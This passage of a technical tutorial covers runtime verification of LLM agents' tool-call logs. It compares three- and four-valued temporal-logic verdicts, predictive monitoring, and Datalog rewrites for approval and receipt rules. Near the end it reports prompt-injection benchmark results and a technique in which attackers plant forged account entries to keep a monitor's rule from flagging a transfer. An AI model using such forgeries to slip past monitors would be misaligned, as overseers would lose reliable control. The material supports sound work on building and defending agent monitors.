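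RV-LTL and the finite-trace scheme can still disagree. After one event, "a second event follows" is true under RV-LTL, which assumes endless runs, but temporarily violated under the finite-trace scheme, because the run may stop there. They also differ on the empty log, where the RV-LTL monitor starts with "presumably true" for every policy that is not settled in advance, because the finite-trace logic it uses has no value for an empty trace. This is misleading for rule E, which requires the agent to read the refund policy. Datalog derives a violation from the empty log, and the finite-trace scheme matches this by starting with "temporarily violated".

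The table below gives the verdicts on the whole refund run. LTL3 and RV-LTL need a convention for what follows `run_end`. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) extends a finished trace with an endless series of empty "skip" steps, and the table does the same.

| After event | B: LTL3 | B: RV-LTL | B: finite trace | C: LTL3 | C: RV-LTL | C: finite trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
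| 1 approval(a) | ? | presumably true | temporarily satisfied | ? | presumably true | temporarily satisfied |
| 2 refund(a) | ? | presumably true | temporarily satisfied | ? | presumably false | temporarily violated |
| 3 refund(b) | false | false | permanently violated | ? | presumably false | temporarily violated |
| 4 receipt(a) | false | false | permanently violated | ? | presumably false | temporarily violated |
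| 5 approval(b) | false | false | permanently violated | ? | presumably false | temporarily violated |
| 6 receipt(b) | false | false | permanently violated | ? | presumably true | temporarily satisfied |
| 7 run_end | false | false | permanently violated | true | true | permanently satisfied |

Without the skip steps, rule C would still have "?" after event 7 under LTL3, because in theory another refund could follow.

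### What the extra values add

For rule B, the fourth value adds nothing, because "?" always becomes "presumably true". This is not so for every safety property, although Amjad and colleagues state that it is. For example, "the event right after an export is a deletion" is a safety property. If the run so far ends with an export, RV-LTL gives "presumably false" when the formula uses the ordinary "next" operator, because that operator is false when no next event exists.

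Rule C benefits more from the four-valued schemes. They show that from event 2 to event 5 at least one receipt is missing, and that after event 6 none is, while LTL3 gives the same symbol six times. The Datalog output names the orders. A sensible display would list rule B's results as "violated" and rule C's as "open". Until `run_end`, rule C's results are unfinished duties, which are useful to an operator as long as nobody labels them breaches.

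A policy can also refer to a temporary verdict. In a ticket-booking example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who pays must also accept the terms, before or after paying. They add a rule that forbids collecting the ticket while that duty is open. Breaking this rule is a permanent violation, because accepting the terms later does not change the fact that the duty was open when the customer collected the ticket. A similar policy for refunds would be "no new refund while an earlier one lacks its receipt", which the agent permanently violates at event 3.

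The booking process also shows how separate verdicts can hide a final violation. Its rules include these two:

- A customer who pays must eventually collect the ticket.
- A customer may collect the ticket or cancel the registration, but not both.

A customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels. The first rule is now temporarily violated, because the ticket could still follow. The second is temporarily satisfied, because the customer has cancelled but has no ticket. Neither verdict is final, and taking the worse of the two gives "temporarily violated". But no continuation can satisfy both rules, because the first requires a ticket and the second forbids one after a cancellation. A monitor that evaluates all the rules together reports a permanent violation as soon as the customer cancels, whereas separate monitors report one only when the process ends. Combining two "?" verdicts causes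 the same problem, and here somebody would want to know the answer early.

### What the extra values bring back

The verdicts "presumably false" and "temporarily violated" can change, unlike LTL3's definite verdicts. Under RV-LTL, Rule C's value changes at events 2 and 6. An operator who blocks actions or sends alerts on "presumably false" gets the same false alarms as one who uses the plain Datalog output.

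RV-LTL estimates no probabilities, although the word "presumably" sounds like a forecast. If 999 of 1,000 refunds get a receipt within a minute, the verdict right after each payment is still "presumably false". Amjad and colleagues call the layering of one logic on another ad hoc and point out that a presumptive answer applies only if the run stops at that point. They propose splitting a policy into parts that allow definite verdicts and parts that don't, then combining the answers for the first group where possible, but they leave the details to future work.

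"Temporarily violated" seems the better label for an operator's screen because it describes the current state of the log without suggesting a prediction. "Open" is better still when the policy is a duty with no deadline, since the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong.

### Three kinds of "unknown"

The verdicts discussed so far are uncertain because later events could change them. Monitors also use words such as "unknown" or "presumably" when a classifier's result is uncertain for something already in the log.

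Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, reuse the four symbols of RV-LTL for this purpose. Their system checks, among others, an agent that plans medical evacuations. Some of the rules require a judgement about free text, such as whether a record contains details that identify a patient. The result is definite if the record is explicitly marked, and only presumptive if the system relies on a heuristic, which in their implementation is a search for words on a fixed list. The value therefore shows what kind of component made the judgement, but a value based on the word list does not come with an error rate.

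Their symbols can have this meaning because none of their rules contains a future duty. Each rule concerns past events or the current state, so extending the trace never changes a verdict. They point out that a requirement such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" would change this. Uncertainty about the future would again be a separate dimension, and every verdict would need both a truth status and a confidence status.

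A refund policy that accepts approvals by email would need both parts. Suppose an email arrives before the refund of order b, and the classifier cannot tell whether "fine by me, I suppose" is an approval. Under rule B, somebody has to read the email, because only earlier approvals count and no later event can help. When a receipt is missing under rule C, the log's contents are clear and the operator has to wait. An ambiguous message that might be the receipt raises both problems, because the duty may already be complete, and if it isn't, a proper receipt may still arrive. A single "presumably" cannot express both, and the operator cannot tell from it whether to read or to wait.

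The two-part verdict would also need a new combination method. Kekatos and colleagues order their four values from satisfied to violated and take the worst. This is reasonable for doubts about evidence, but for open duties it would miss conflicts like the one between the ticket and the cancellation.

A third kind of "unknown" comes from the rules themselves. The introduction to negation mentioned orders that count as held unless released, and as released unless held:

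```
held(O) :- order(O), not released(O).
released(O) :- order(O), not held(O).
```

This program is not stratified, so it cannot be evaluated in layers as usual. The *well-founded semantics* handles such programs by adding a third truth value, "undefined". A fact is undefined if it depends on itself through "not" and nothing else in the program settles it. With only these two rules, `held(b)` and `released(b)` are both undefined.

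The two facts stay undefined even if the log is complete, every classifier output is certain, and the run has ended. A logged release order could settle them if another rule derived `released(b)` from it. Otherwise, the author has to decide what the rules should mean. Operators can rule out this value by restricting policies to stratified programs, which never produce it. If an engine does return "undefined", the result should go to whoever maintains the rules, since the person watching the run can do nothing about it.

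### Counting only the continuations that can happen

LTL3 considers every conceivable continuation, including ones the system could never produce. *Predictive monitoring* uses a model of the system to exclude those. It gives the verdict "true" if every continuation the model allows satisfies the policy, "false" if every one violates it, and "?" otherwise. Because it considers fewer continuations, it gives more prefixes a definite verdict. The skip steps in the table were a small example, since they excluded every continuation in which the agent acts after `run_end`.

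Some researchers use "predictive" differently, as Leucker (2025) notes in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*. They call a monitor predictive if it takes one observed execution of a concurrent program and works out the other orders in which the same events could have occurred. The method here instead considers how the run could continue.

Ferrando and colleagues apply predictive monitoring to a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. The rover visits waypoints and measures radiation. If a reading is orange or red, it must return to the entry point and abort the mission. Its designers had already written a formal model of this behaviour. Once the rover records a red reading, the model allows only continuations that end in an abort, so the monitor can settle three policies before the abort happens:

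- "The mission is completed" becomes false.
- "High radiation eventually leads to an abort" becomes true.
- "The rover visits all five waypoints" becomes false if it has not yet visited them all.

Plain LTL3 would give "?" for all three at that point.

These verdicts assume that the run follows the model. If the rover ignores the reading and drives on, contrary to the model, neither "true" nor "false" is justified. The monitor therefore first checks each event against the model and returns a fourth result, "rejected", when the run departs from it. The definition needs this check because, if a prefix has no continuation in the model, it is vacuously true both that every continuation satisfies the policy and that every continuation violates it, so both definite verdicts would apply.

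### Is there a usable model of a language-model agent?

*COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network on runtime verification, points out that a monitor needs a system model to know which extensions are possible. Such a model is hard to justify for a language-model agent. The rover's designers chose and documented its behaviour, but nobody specifies an agent's next step that way. The agent samples the text of each tool call, so almost any call that the interface accepts has some chance of occurring. Its next step also depends on emails, web pages and tool results that it has not read yet, and an attacker may have written some of them.

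A definite verdict requires a claim about every possible continuation of a run. A model fitted to past runs can't support that claim, because it could only show what the agent usually does. The fitted model would also go out of date, because many organisations buy their language models from vendors, who update them on their own schedule.

Prediction can also become circular. Suppose the model assumes that the agent never pays a refund without an earlier approval. The policy behind rule B is then "true" on the empty log, and the monitor has nothing left to check. If the agent did pay such a refund, the check against the model would reject the run, but that check would test the same condition as rule B.

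Predictions avoid this problem when they are used only to help choose actions. Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, proposes rules that pair a condition on the recorded past with a requirement on the future. At each step, the system supplies a set of predicted continuations. The monitor finds the rules whose conditions hold on the real log and discards the predictions that break their requirements. The system then uses the remaining predictions to help choose its next action. Because the monitor doesn't use the predictions to reach early verdicts, they need not cover everything that could happen.

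A developer could do something similar with simulated continuations of the refund run. If the receipt for order b is missing from all twenty simulations, that is a good reason to remind the agent about it. The violation is still not final, because the real run may differ from all twenty.

Definite predictions are easier to defend when they rest on limits that the software around the agent enforces. These hold whatever text the language model generates. Three examples show how they settle verdicts earlier:

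- **A fixed tool list.** If no available tool can delete anything, "the agent deletes nothing" is true from the start. A policy that requires the agent to delete its copy after an export is violated as soon as the agent exports the data.
- **A cap on refunds.** If the payment tool accepts at most two refunds per run, rule C's clean verdict becomes final at event 6, when both receipts are in the log. Without the cap it becomes final only at `run_end`.
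- **A step budget.** Suppose the software stops the run after four events. After event 3, two receipts are missing and only one event remains, so the violation of rule C is already final.

The last example assumes that each receipt is a separate event and counts towards the budget. If the payment provider can add receipts to the log after the agent has used up its steps, the budget can't be used to rule out later receipts. A step budget also guarantees that the agent eventually stops acting, which rules out the endless runs on which some policies never get a final verdict.

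*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows how a monitor's developer can declare assumptions about the run. The monitor treats the policy as a symbolic formula and solves it step by step as observations arrive. The assumptions make its verdicts more precise, even if some inputs are inexact or missing. Because the assumptions are declared, the monitor can also check them during the run and raise an alarm if one fails, as *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* recommends.

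Agent operators should expect such failures, because people change limits while agents are working. If someone extends the budget from four steps to ten after event 3, both receipts can still arrive, so the "final" violation verdict for rule C was premature. A monitor that uses limits to make verdicts final should store each final verdict with the limits it depends on.

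## How can open verdicts be computed for Datalog rules?

To give a four-valued verdict, a monitor must find out whether any extension of the run could change a rule's current output. It cannot try the extensions one by one, because there are infinitely many. Runtime verification has exact methods for policies that don't involve data values such as order numbers. No exact method covers all Datalog rules, but evaluating the rules twice gives a quick answer that never wrongly calls a violation final.

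### Exact answers when events carry no data

Suppose a run concerns a single order, and its only events are "approval", "refund" and "other". The policy is that the agent pays no refund until a supervisor approves, and that the supervisor eventually approves. In LTL this is "not refund U approval", where U means "until".

Leucker recounts how to build an LTL3 monitor for such a formula from two Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads endless runs and accepts those that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The construction has four steps:

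1. Build one automaton for the policy and one for its negation. The policy's automaton starts in "waiting" and moves to "approved" on an approval. A refund in "waiting" leaves it with no state to go to. The automaton for the negation also starts in "waiting", but a refund moves it to "paid early" and an approval leaves it with no state. It accepts runs that stay in "waiting" forever, because a run without any approval violates the policy too.
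2. For each state, check whether the automaton accepts at least one endless run that starts there. States that fail this check are dead. This example has none.
3. Make both automata deterministic by tracking the set of states that each could be in.
4. Run them side by side on the log. If the policy's automaton has no live state left, the verdict is "false". If the other one has none left, the verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "?".

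| Log so far | Automaton for the policy | Automaton for the negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| other | waiting | waiting | ? |
| other, approval | approved | none | true |
| other, refund | none | paid early | false |

The finished monitor has three states, one for each row, and each new event requires one table lookup. Building a monitor can take a lot of computation, because the Büchi automaton may be exponentially larger than the formula and step 3 can add a second exponential increase. A better construction would not make the monitor smaller, since Leucker's last step already minimises it.

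*Formula progression* avoids building the automata in advance. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. "φ U ψ" becomes "ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds from the next event on". For the refund policy this gives:

- After "other": false or (true and the original formula), which simplifies to the original formula.
- After "approval": true or (something), which simplifies to true.
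- After "refund": false or (false and something), which simplifies to false.

Amjad and colleagues prove that this method gives exactly the LTL3 verdicts if the monitor recognises every formula equivalent to "true" or "false". Ordinary simplification misses some of these formulas. For example, "the next event is a refund, or the next event is not a refund" is true on the empty log, but a simplifier that treats each "next" separately can't reduce it to "true" until an event has arrived. To catch every such case, the monitor could translate the current formula and its negation into Büchi automata and check both, but this requires much of the computation that progression was meant to avoid. The formula can also grow exponentially as the run continues. Amjad and colleagues cite experience that simplifying after every event prevents this growth in most practical cases, but not all.

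### What order numbers do to the automaton

A monitor for Rule B, which forbids a refund without an earlier approval, needs only a few states for one order. With n orders, it must record which of them have an approval. If two logs differ in whether order x has one, a refund of x is a violation after one log and permitted after the other, so the monitor must be in different states after the two logs. It therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states, which is more than a million for 20 orders. If the number of orders isn't known in advance, no finite number of states is enough.

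A monitor can avoid this problem for rule B by starting a small automaton for each order as it appears, since the rule never connects one order with another. The approach fails for a policy about which documents influenced an email, because a recursive rule follows chains of any length through files that the agent may have created.

Ronca, Kaminski and colleagues (2022), in *The delay and window size problems in rule-based stream reasoning*, fix the set of objects before the data arrives, which makes automata-based methods usable again. They call this a mild assumption, which is true of their example, temperature sensors in a wind farm. An agent's tools are usually fixed too, but order numbers and file names are not, because customers supply new order numbers and the agent makes up file names during the run.

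### Evaluating the rules twice

Datalog can handle new order numbers, so it makes sense to keep the rules and evaluate them twice on different facts. The first evaluation assumes that the negated relations gain no more facts, and the second assumes that they gain every fact that could still arrive. No later event can remove a violation that the second evaluation still derives.

For rule A, which requires an approval at any time, the second evaluation needs these rules:

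```
% next(N) holds the position of the next event
approval_max(S, O) :- approval(S, O).
approval_max(N, O) :- next(N), refund(T, O).
approved_max(O) :- approval_max(S, O).
certain_a(O) :- refund(T, O), not approved_max(O).
```

The relation `approval_max` contains the recorded approvals and, for every refunded order, an imagined approval at the next position. Rules B and C get second versions in the same way, with imagined receipts for rule C. After event 3 of the refund run, the next position is 4 and the results are as follows:

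| Rule | Violations if nothing more arrives | Violations if everything arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no approval at any time | b | none | b open |
| B: no earlier approval | b | b | b final |
| C: no later receipt | a, b | none | a and b open |

Under rule A, the imagined approval of b removes the violation, so the verdict on b is open. The same approval has no effect under rule B, because it comes at position 4, after the refund at position 3. Under rule C, imagined receipts at position 4 remove both violations, because they come after both refunds.

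For these three rules, the left-hand column is the ordinary Datalog output, so a monitor that already runs the rules only needs to add the second evaluation. When `run_end` arrives, the monitor deletes the `next` fact, which removes the imagined events. Both evaluations then give the same result, and every remaining violation is final.

This scheme can also encode limits on how the run may continue. If a supervisor's refusal is irrevocable, the author can add `not refused(O)` to the rule that derives possible future approvals. A refusal for order b then makes rule A's violation final before the run ends.

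One imagined position is enough here because each rule compares a recorded refund with a single later event. If a refund instead needed an approval and then a receipt, both after the payment, the rule's author would have to supply at least two future positions. With only position 4, the imagined receipt could not come after the imagined approval, and the monitor would wrongly report a final violation.

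Rules with several layers of negation need more care, because each "not" swaps the roles of the two assumptions. Rule D, for example, derives a violation when no password part is unread. To show that a violation is certain, the monitor may count only the readings already in the log. To show that one is possible, it assumes that the agent will also read the missing parts. If the agent has read two of three parts, the ordinary output contains no violation, but one is still possible. In the finite-trace scheme, this verdict is "temporarily satisfied".

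The method is *sound*, meaning that every violation it labels certain is final. The proof works up through the layers from the bottom. In any extension, an input relation contains every recorded fact and nothing beyond the recorded and imagined ones. A rule without negation preserves these bounds because adding input never removes output. A negated condition that holds against the largest version of a relation also holds against every smaller version. Therefore, if the engine derives a violation from the smallest version of each non-negated relation and the largest version of each negated one, that violation appears in every extension. Each evaluation takes polynomial time, like that of any stratified program.

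### Van Gelder's alternating fixpoint

The two evaluations resemble the *alternating fixpoint*, Allen Van Gelder's 1989 method for computing the well-founded semantics. It starts by letting every "not" succeed, which derives too many facts. It then tests each "not" against this overestimate and derives too few. Testing against the underestimate gives a tighter overestimate, and the process repeats until neither estimate changes. Facts in the final overestimate but not the final underestimate are undefined.

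On a stratified program, the two estimates meet at the ordinary answer and nothing stays undefined. The gap between the two evaluations of the refund rules has a different source, namely events that may still arrive. An author can reproduce it in Van Gelder's setting by writing that uncertainty into the program:

```
arrives(N, O) :- next(N), refund(T, O), not stays_away(N, O).
stays_away(N, O) :- next(N), refund(T, O), not arrives(N, O).
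```

If `arrives` stands for a later approval and a rule derives `approved` from it, the approval of b is undefined after event 3. The violation of rule A is therefore also undefined, while the violation of rule B remains true. An engine that supports the well-founded semantics can thus compute open verdicts without a second copy of each rule. The operator's screen should show these undefined results as "open", since the author made them undefined on purpose.

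### Inevitable violations that the method misses

Soundness guarantees only that the method never calls a violation final too early. It can still leave a verdict open after the last chance to comply has gone. Take two rules about files:

```
% F: an opened file has no later close
closed_after(X, T) :- open(T, X), close(S, X), S > T.
violation_f(X) :- open(T, X), not closed_after(X, T).
```

% G: a close has no earlier approval
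cleared(X, S) :- close(S, X), close_approval(R, X), R < S.
violation_g(X) :- close(S, X), not cleared(X, S).
```

The agent opens a ledger at event 1, and at event 2 a supervisor irrevocably refuses permission to close it. Rule F's verdict is open, because the agent could close the ledger at event 3. Rule G yields nothing, because the log contains no close. But the agent breaks rule F if it never closes the ledger and rule G if it does, so the run has been in permanent violation since event 2, as in the earlier example of the customer who had to collect a ticket after cancelling.

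The method misses this because it allows each rule a different future. It assumes a close for rule F and no close for rule G, but no single run can satisfy both assumptions.

Three-valued evaluation of LTL has the same weakness if it evaluates each part of a formula separately. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, define such an evaluation, which takes the better of two values for "or" and swaps true and false for "not". On the empty log, it gives "p or not p" the value "?", although the formula is true in every run. They prove that whenever this method gives "true" or "false", LTL3 gives the same verdict, so it is also sound. The method takes polynomial time, while finding the exact LTL3 verdict requires solving a PSPACE-complete problem, for which every known method can take exponential time.

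For Datalog rules the exact problem is worse than slow. Let `p1` and `p2` be output relations of two negation-free programs that read the same log, and add these rules:

```
witness :- p1(X), not p2(X).
violation_w :- not witness.
```

On the empty log, `violation_w` is final exactly if `p2` has every answer that `p1` has on every log. An algorithm that could always recognise final violations could therefore also decide whether one Datalog program has all of another's answers on every log. That problem is undecidable, which is also why there is no exact test for monotonicity.

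A monitor can still catch some conflicts by splitting the future into cases. For the ledger, if a close comes, rule G is certainly violated because no approval can precede the close. If no close comes, rule F is certainly violated. Both cases end in a violation, so the verdict is final. Each uncertain event doubles the number of cases, so ten events give 1,024. It seems sensible to use case splitting only for pairs of rules where one requires an action that the other restricts, and to use the two evaluations for everything else.

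### When all answers for a moment are settled

Researchers working on rules over data streams have studied a version of the problem that algorithms can solve exactly. *Stream Reasoning in Temporal Datalog* (Ronca, Kaminski and colleagues, 2017) uses Datalog without negation. Facts have a time, and rules can refer to a fixed number of steps earlier or later. In the paper's running example, a wind turbine shuts down after three high temperature readings in a row, and a shutdown means that the turbine was already malfunctioning at the first of the three. A single high reading at time 0 therefore leaves open whether the turbine was malfunctioning at that time. A normal reading at time 1 settles the question; otherwise it stays open until time 2.

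They call a time point *definitive* if no future data can change the answers for it. To test this, they add a "critical update" to the log. The update contains every possible fact about the next moment, using all known objects and one invented object that stands for all new ones. Extra rules copy these facts to every later moment. If the answers for the time point stay the same, it is definitive. The imagined approvals and receipts above use the same idea.

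Because the rules have no negation, extra facts can only add answers, so one largest future covers all the others and the test is exact. With negation, there may be no such largest future, as the ledger shows. For fixed rules and a growing log, the test is PSPACE-complete, but it takes polynomial time if the rules are not recursive and all times in a rule are fixed distances apart.

The test is also useful for violation rules whose helper relation has no negation, such as rule C. Once the helper's answers for a position are definitive, applying "not" to them gives a final verdict. In the refund run, the answers for position 2 become definitive at event 4, when the receipt for order a arrives, and those for position 3 at event 6.

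Checking this after every event may be too slow, so Ronca and colleagues also ask whether a fixed *delay* is always long enough. The delay is 2 for malfunctions and 0 for shutdowns. Rule B, written in their style, carries each approval forward in time and needs no delay. Rule C would have to carry each receipt back to every earlier moment, so no delay is long enough.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a given delay is long enough. For non-recursive rules the problem is co-NEXP-complete, which is harder than PSPACE as far as anyone knows, but the computation only has to run once, before the monitor starts. The 2022 paper by Ronca and colleagues shows that if the set of objects is fixed, the problem can be solved in exponential space for recursive rules too. Rule writers can often avoid this computation. The same paper shows that every program without recursion towards the past has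 a valid delay at most proportional to the program's size, and a quick syntactic check can recognise these programs.

### Listing what an open verdict depends on

An operator who sees "b open" may want to know what would settle it. In *Hypothetical answers to continuous queries over data streams*, Cruz-Filipe, Gaspar and Nunes (2019) attach this information to each answer. A *hypothetical answer* consists of a possible result and a minimal set of future facts that would make it true. The answer is *supported* if recorded facts also contribute to it, and the system lists those facts as evidence. This label excludes results that depend entirely on future facts.

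After one high reading from a turbine, the system returns a possible malfunction as an answer, with that reading as evidence and two more high readings as hypotheses. When the next high reading arrives, the system moves it from the hypotheses to the evidence. If that reading does not arrive on time, the system drops the answer. Once no hypotheses remain, the answer is final.

With negation, a hypothesis can also be that something does *not* happen. Suppose rule C had a deadline, so that a receipt must arrive within two events of the refund. The possible violations in the refund run would then develop like this:

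| After event | Order a is in violation if | Order b is in violation if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refund(a) | no receipt at 3 or 4 | not yet listed |
| 3 refund(b) | no receipt at 4 | no receipt at 4 or 5 |
| 4 receipt(a) | dropped | no receipt at 5 |
| 5 approval(b) | dropped | final violation |

The receipt for b at event 6 comes too late. An operator could have seen at event 3 what was missing for b and when it was due.

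The system also reports each answer as soon as it is settled, whereas the 2017 algorithm of Ronca and colleagues outputs answers in time order. With that algorithm, an unsettled refund would delay the verdicts on all later refunds.

Updates take more computation with negation because the algorithm must also track possible answers for every negated relation, and an update can take exponential time. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for programs that are stratified once each relation has a separate copy for every time point. This condition permits some loops through "not". For example, an order may be held at one step if nobody released it at the previous step, and released if nobody held it at the previous step. Ordinary stratification excludes this pair of rules, but with separate copies, each copy depends only on earlier ones. *Can't you answer while you wait?* (2025) extends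 hypothetical answers, including those with negation, to data that arrives late and out of order, and shows that an algorithm can still compute them in finite time.

An operator cannot tell from a list of missing events which open verdict to check first. Bartocci and colleagues suggest using the run's own history. In one of their examples, a request at step 1 receives its grant at step 3, while a request at step 4 is still waiting when the trace ends. In another, every earlier request waited two steps and the last one has just arrived. Plain LTL3 gives "?" for both. Their method compares the current wait with the longest one seen so far and predicts a violation only in the first example. For refunds, this would put unusually late receipts at the top of the list. The prediction can still be wrong, because the first slow receipt in a run looks the same as one that will never come.

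### Waiting until the deadline has passed

MonPoly, an established monitoring tool, avoids open verdicts by reporting nothing until it has the relevant events. Its policies are written in *metric first-order temporal logic*, which adds time limits and variables for data values to LTL. A typical policy is "Every refund gets a receipt for the same order within an hour."

*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) explains that MonPoly requires a time limit on every operator that refers to the future, except an "always" around the whole policy. Rule C without a deadline is therefore not a valid MonPoly policy. With a one-hour deadline, MonPoly gives a verdict on each refund once the hour is over.

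This delay matters little for a missing receipt, since nobody can be sure of the violation any earlier, but it can matter a lot for a prohibition. Suppose a condition must hold for three time units and fails immediately. The 2017 paper's prototype reports the failure at once, while MonPoly reports it at the first event after the three units have passed. If the agent hangs and logs nothing more, that event may never come, so the logging software would need to add regular time signals. The paper also found MonPoly up to a thousand times faster than the prototype on the policies both could handle. MonPoly's approach seems fine for audits, where a late report does little harm, but poorly suited to stopping an agent about to break a prohibition.

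Policies that refer only to the past can be checked without waiting for later events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five such policies for MonPoly in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each policy requires an earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. They applied the policies to recorded agent runs from existing security benchmarks. MonPoly flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of the 483 multi-step attacks in STAC. Two other monitoring tools, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same attacks.

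On recorded GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, the policies flagged 70.1% of successful attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, including 79.2% of those in the banking tasks. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so "no earlier approval" was true of every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple keyword list would have produced the same verdicts.

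## How can a rule be rewritten so that its violations never have to be withdrawn?

Computing open verdicts leaves the rules unchanged but requires extra evaluation. This evaluation is often unnecessary if the rule is rewritten to derive a violation only once nothing can cancel it.

*The Free Termination Property of Queries Over Time* (Power and Koutris, 2025) studies when the answer to a query over growing data can no longer change. One of its example queries checks whether the data contain R(c) but not S(c). Once S(c) arrives, the answer is "no" forever. Until then, a "yes" is never final, because S(c) may still arrive. Rule A has this form, with refunds as R and approvals as S, so while the run continues, its clean verdict on an order can become final but its violations cannot. A rewrite has to add a condition that establishes that the missing approval can no longer arrive.

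### Anchor the negation to a past event

*Past-anchored negation* is a negated condition that concerns only events before an event the rule has already matched. It turns rule A into rule B:

```
% before: rule A
violation_a(O) :- refund(T, O), not approved(O).

% after: rule B, which counts only approvals before T
violation_b(O) :- refund(T, O), not approved_before(O, T).
```

Rule B's violations are final because appended events come after T. The rewrite suits only policies that require permission in advance, since later approvals no longer count.

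The past condition can be more complicated than "some approval exists". Suppose supervisors may revoke approvals:

```
revoked(O, S, T) :- refund(T, O), approval(S, O), revocation(R, O), S < R, R < T.
valid_approval(O, T) :- refund(T, O), approval(S, O), S < T, not revoked(O, S, T).
violation_b2(O) :- refund(T, O), not valid_approval(O, T).
```

This rule has two negations, but both concern events before the refund, so its violations are still final. A revocation after the refund has no effect, which seems right because the agent had permission when it paid.

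A past condition can also have a time limit. One policy that Kekatos and colleagues tested requires consent within the 24 hours before an export. An export 12 hours after consent is allowed, but one 48 hours after is a violation unless the user consented again within the 24 hours before it. The monitor never has to wait, because the time limit covers only the period before the export.

Another of their rules flags a bank transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced the number of harmless runs flagged from 11 to 6 out of 25, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Attackers could also plant a line that looked like an account entry, which made the payee "known" in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. Past-anchoring makes a violation permanent once the rule derives it, but a forged earlier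 fact can stop the rule from deriving it at all. Kekatos and colleagues then counted only payees returned by lookups the agent had made, which kept the planted lines from working without reducing detection.

### Add a deadline

Rule C cannot be anchored to the past of the refund, because a receipt comes after the payment. A deadline gives it a later event to use as an anchor. In this version a receipt must arrive within two events, and `event(N)` holds for every position N in the log:

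```
% before: rule C
receipted_after(O, T) :- refund(T, O), receipt(S, O), S > T.
violation_c(O) :- refund(T, O), not receipted_after(O, T).

% after: two events allowed
in_time(O, T) :- refund(T, O), receipt(S, O), S > T, S <= T + 2.
expired(T) :- refund(T, O), event(N), N >= T + 2.
expired(T) :- refund(T, O), run_end(E), E > T.
violation_c2(O) :- refund(T, O), expired(T), not in_time(O, T).
```

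As in the earlier example with the same deadline, order a's receipt is on time and order b becomes a final violation at event 5. The receipt for b at event 6 doesn't cancel the violation because 6 is greater than 3 + 2. If the policy allows three events instead, the receipt for b is on time and the run has no violation. Compliance depends on this number, so whoever owns the policy should set it.

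The second rule for `expired` covers runs that end early. Without it, an agent that pays a refund and stops at the next event would never reach the deadline, and the missing receipt would go unreported. The engine must also load each event completely before it evaluates the rules. If it added `event(5)` before the receipt at position 5, it could derive a violation and then have to withdraw it.

Written policies usually give deadlines in hours rather than events. If `time(S, D)` records the clock reading D, in seconds, of the event at position S, a one-hour limit looks like this:

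```
in_hour(O, T) :- refund(T, O), time(T, C), receipt(S, O), time(S, D),
                 S > T, D <= C + 3600.
hour_over(T) :- refund(T, O), time(T, C), time(N, D), D > C + 3600.
hour_over(T) :- refund(T, O), run_end(E), E > T.
violation_c3(O) :- refund(T, O), hour_over(T), not in_hour(O, T).
```

The first rule for `hour_over` uses ">" rather than ">=" because two events can share a clock reading. An event stamped exactly one hour after the refund might be followed by a receipt with the same stamp. The clock readings in the log must also never go backwards.

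The violation appears only when an event arrives after the hour is over, so the log needs timer events in case the agent hangs. A timer that fires every minute delays the violation by up to about a minute. When refunds are rare, a single timer for each refund, set to fire just after the refund's deadline, adds fewer log entries.

Event-recognition systems use the same kind of deadline rule. *Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition* (Mantenoglou, 2026) gives an example in which a repaired device counts as verified and becomes trusted three steps later, unless something ends its verified status in between. The rule derives "trusted" at step T, when the waiting period ends, by checking steps T − 3, T − 2 and T − 1. A deadline violation should also be dated to the end of the waiting period, because the agent had not yet done anything wrong at the time of the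 refund.

### Wait for a completeness marker

A *completeness marker* is a recorded statement that no more facts of a given kind, or before a given point, will arrive. The broadest one is `run_end`:

```
% after: rule C, judged at the end of the run
violation_c4(O) :- run_end(E), refund(T, O), not receipted_after(O, T).
```

This rule is monotone in the trace because nothing follows `run_end`. On a finished run it gives the same violations as rule C, so the policy's meaning doesn't change. However, it reports violations only after the run ends, and if the software crashes before writing `run_end`, it never reports them.

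Li and colleagues combine this approach with past-anchoring. Their system blocks a pending tool call as soon as a precondition fails, but waits until the run ends to judge a duty that depends on a later step.

A narrower marker can come sooner. Suppose the accounts department stops taking approvals at some point in the run, and the log records this as `approvals_closed(M)`. Rule A can then become:

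```
signed_off(O, M) :- approvals_closed(M), approval(S, O), S < M.
violation_a3(O) :- refund(T, O), approvals_closed(M), not signed_off(O, M).
```

When the marker arrives, every refund without an approval becomes a violation. If the agent later pays another refund without an approval, the rule reports it at once. Law and colleagues describe the same behaviour for the set difference R − S on streams. A system must see all of S before it can return anything, but after that it can return results as each new element of R arrives.

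If somebody breaks the promise and approves an order after the marker, the condition `S < M` keeps the violation in place. Without the condition, the late approval would cancel a violation that the monitor had already reported as final.

A marker can also include evidence that the monitor can check. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shopping cart stored on several servers, where a checkout message may arrive before some of the customer's earlier changes. In the improved design, the checkout message carries a manifest of the customer's earlier changes, and each server waits until it has processed all of them. An approval service could likewise list the approvals it has issued, so the monitor can compare the list with the log before acting on the marker.

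### Replace an absence by a recorded refusal

Sometimes the log can record the bad decision itself. Rule A then needs no negation:

```
% after: rule A, based on refusals
violation_a4(O) :- refund(T, O), approval_denied(S, O).
```

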